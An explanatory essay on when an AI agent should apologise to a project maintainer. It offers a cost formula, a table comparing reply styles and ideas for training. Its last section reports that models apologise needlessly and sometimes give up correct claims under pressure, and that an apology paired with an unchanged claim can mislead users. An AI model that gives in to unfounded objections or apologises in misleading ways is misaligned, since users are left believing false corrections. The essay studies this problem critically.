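An agent usually has to decide without knowing whether it has offended anyone. Suppose that a needless apology costs *a*, that an unmended offence costs *b*, and that the probability of an offence is *p*. Apologising wastes *a* if there was no offence, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. Saying nothing has an expected cost of *pb*. Apologising is better when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which means when

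*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If an unrepaired offence does four times as much harm as a needless apology, *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and the threshold for apologising is 20%. In an earlier example, two contributors read the same terse reply and put the chance that the maintainer was annoyed at 13% and 47%. If they treat annoyance as a sign of offence, only the second should apologise. Both apply the rule correctly, but the second contributor's apology is probably needless, because the 47% estimate comes from a mistaken belief about the project's habits.

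The formula assumes that an apology always mends the offence. If it works only with probability *s*, the threshold becomes

*a* / (*a* + *sb*).

If the harms stay the same, an apology that works half the time is worth making only when the probability of a misstep is above 33%. If repeated failures have reduced the apology's chance of working to 10%, the threshold rises to 71%. An agent that has already apologised twice for the same mistake should therefore focus on not repeating it.

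### Four replies to the maintainer

The agent also has to choose what kind of reply to send. Four possible responses to "Closing. See the contributing guide." are:

- Silence: the agent sends nothing.
- A short acknowledgement: "Thanks. I missed the rule about opening an issue first and will do that."
- A question: "Could you explain what was wrong with my submission?"
- A long apology: three paragraphs about how much the agent regrets the inconvenience and respects the maintainer's work.

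Each reply takes the maintainer some effort to read, whether or not the agent gave offence. If the agent did, the reply may not repair all the harm. The expected loss is the reading effort plus the probability of offence multiplied by the remaining harm. The table uses invented values on the same scale as before, where an unrepaired offence counts as a loss of 4.

| Reply | Effort to read | Harm left after an offence | Expected cost at 13% | Expected cost at 47% |
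|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 4 | 0.52 | 1.88 |
| Short acknowledgement | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Question | 1 | 4 | 1.52 | 2.88 |
| Long apology | 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.47 |

The short acknowledgement is best at both probabilities because it is quick to read and names the mistake, takes responsibility and states what the agent will do. At 13%, its advantage over silence is small and would disappear if the burden of reading it exceeded 0.39. The long apology is better than silence only at 47%. It also tends to be vague about the mistake, since an agent that knew which rule it had broken could say so in one sentence.

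Skipping a separate apology looks better if the agent corrects its mistake. A maintainer who finds a properly opened issue the next day gets the most useful part of an apology, the correction, without having to read an extra message. The agent could also acknowledge the mistake in the new issue's description, which the maintainer has to read anyway.

The question does worst because the maintainer has already answered it by pointing to the guide. The agent could reasonably ask about something the guide leaves open, such as whether a one-line fix counts when the guide requires an issue for every "significant change". But it should ask only once. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which people usually gave up trying to clear up a problem after one or two turns, while models asked more and more questions as a conversation went on.

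None of these drawbacks has been measured, and they would change with the offence. After a public attack, silence would leave far more harm unrepaired, and a longer apology that dealt with each false statement would be worth reading. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* recommends using as many of the six parts of an apology as possible after a serious mistake, but a skipped step in a guide isn't a serious mistake.

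### Does rewarding repair teach agents to give in?

If developers try to teach agents to repair missteps by rewarding them for backing down when somebody disapproves, a model would do best by apologising for everything and abandoning its position whenever anyone objected, even when it was right. On the group-chat benchmark SCENE, for example, a model that gave way to every remark would have a perfect repair rate.

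Models already apologise readily. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models' answers to questions of fact, explanation and advice, and collected 32,340 replies. They used templated challenges, such as "That's completely false," whether or not the answer was right. The models apologised in 33% of replies overall, from 22.5% after mildly worded challenges to 42.4% after strongly worded ones. About 96% of their first answers to the factual questions had been correct, so most of the apologies on those questions were probably needless.

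However, apologising and giving in were largely separate. The models kept their original claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of those without one. They dropped it in 15% of all replies, ranging from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for an old 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The exact percentages are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed in only 69% of cases on whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. But the wide range shows that a model can be polite under pressure without giving in easily, so training in repair need not produce a model that gives in.

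If an agent apologises but repeats its claim, a user who reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" may believe that it has corrected something. The agent should therefore say what it is apologising for. If it reported a real bug in the wrong place, it could apologise for where it reported the bug and still maintain that the bug exists.

An agent can defer to a project's members on their norms and still insist on evidence about the software. The members decide whether contributors must open an issue first, so an agent that gives way on this isn't abandoning a correct answer. But their opinions don't affect whether the code crashes, and a maintainer's irritation isn't evidence either way.

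A training method could include three kinds of case: real offences, harmless messages that look curt, and mistaken criticism of correct work. The model would lose points for missing an offence or apologising needlessly, and earn points for what it did next rather than for saying sorry. This would remove the incentive to apologise to everyone, but only if the judge can tell the three cases apart. Human annotators often disagree about what a short remark means, and a model used as the judge may make the same mistakes as the model being trained.
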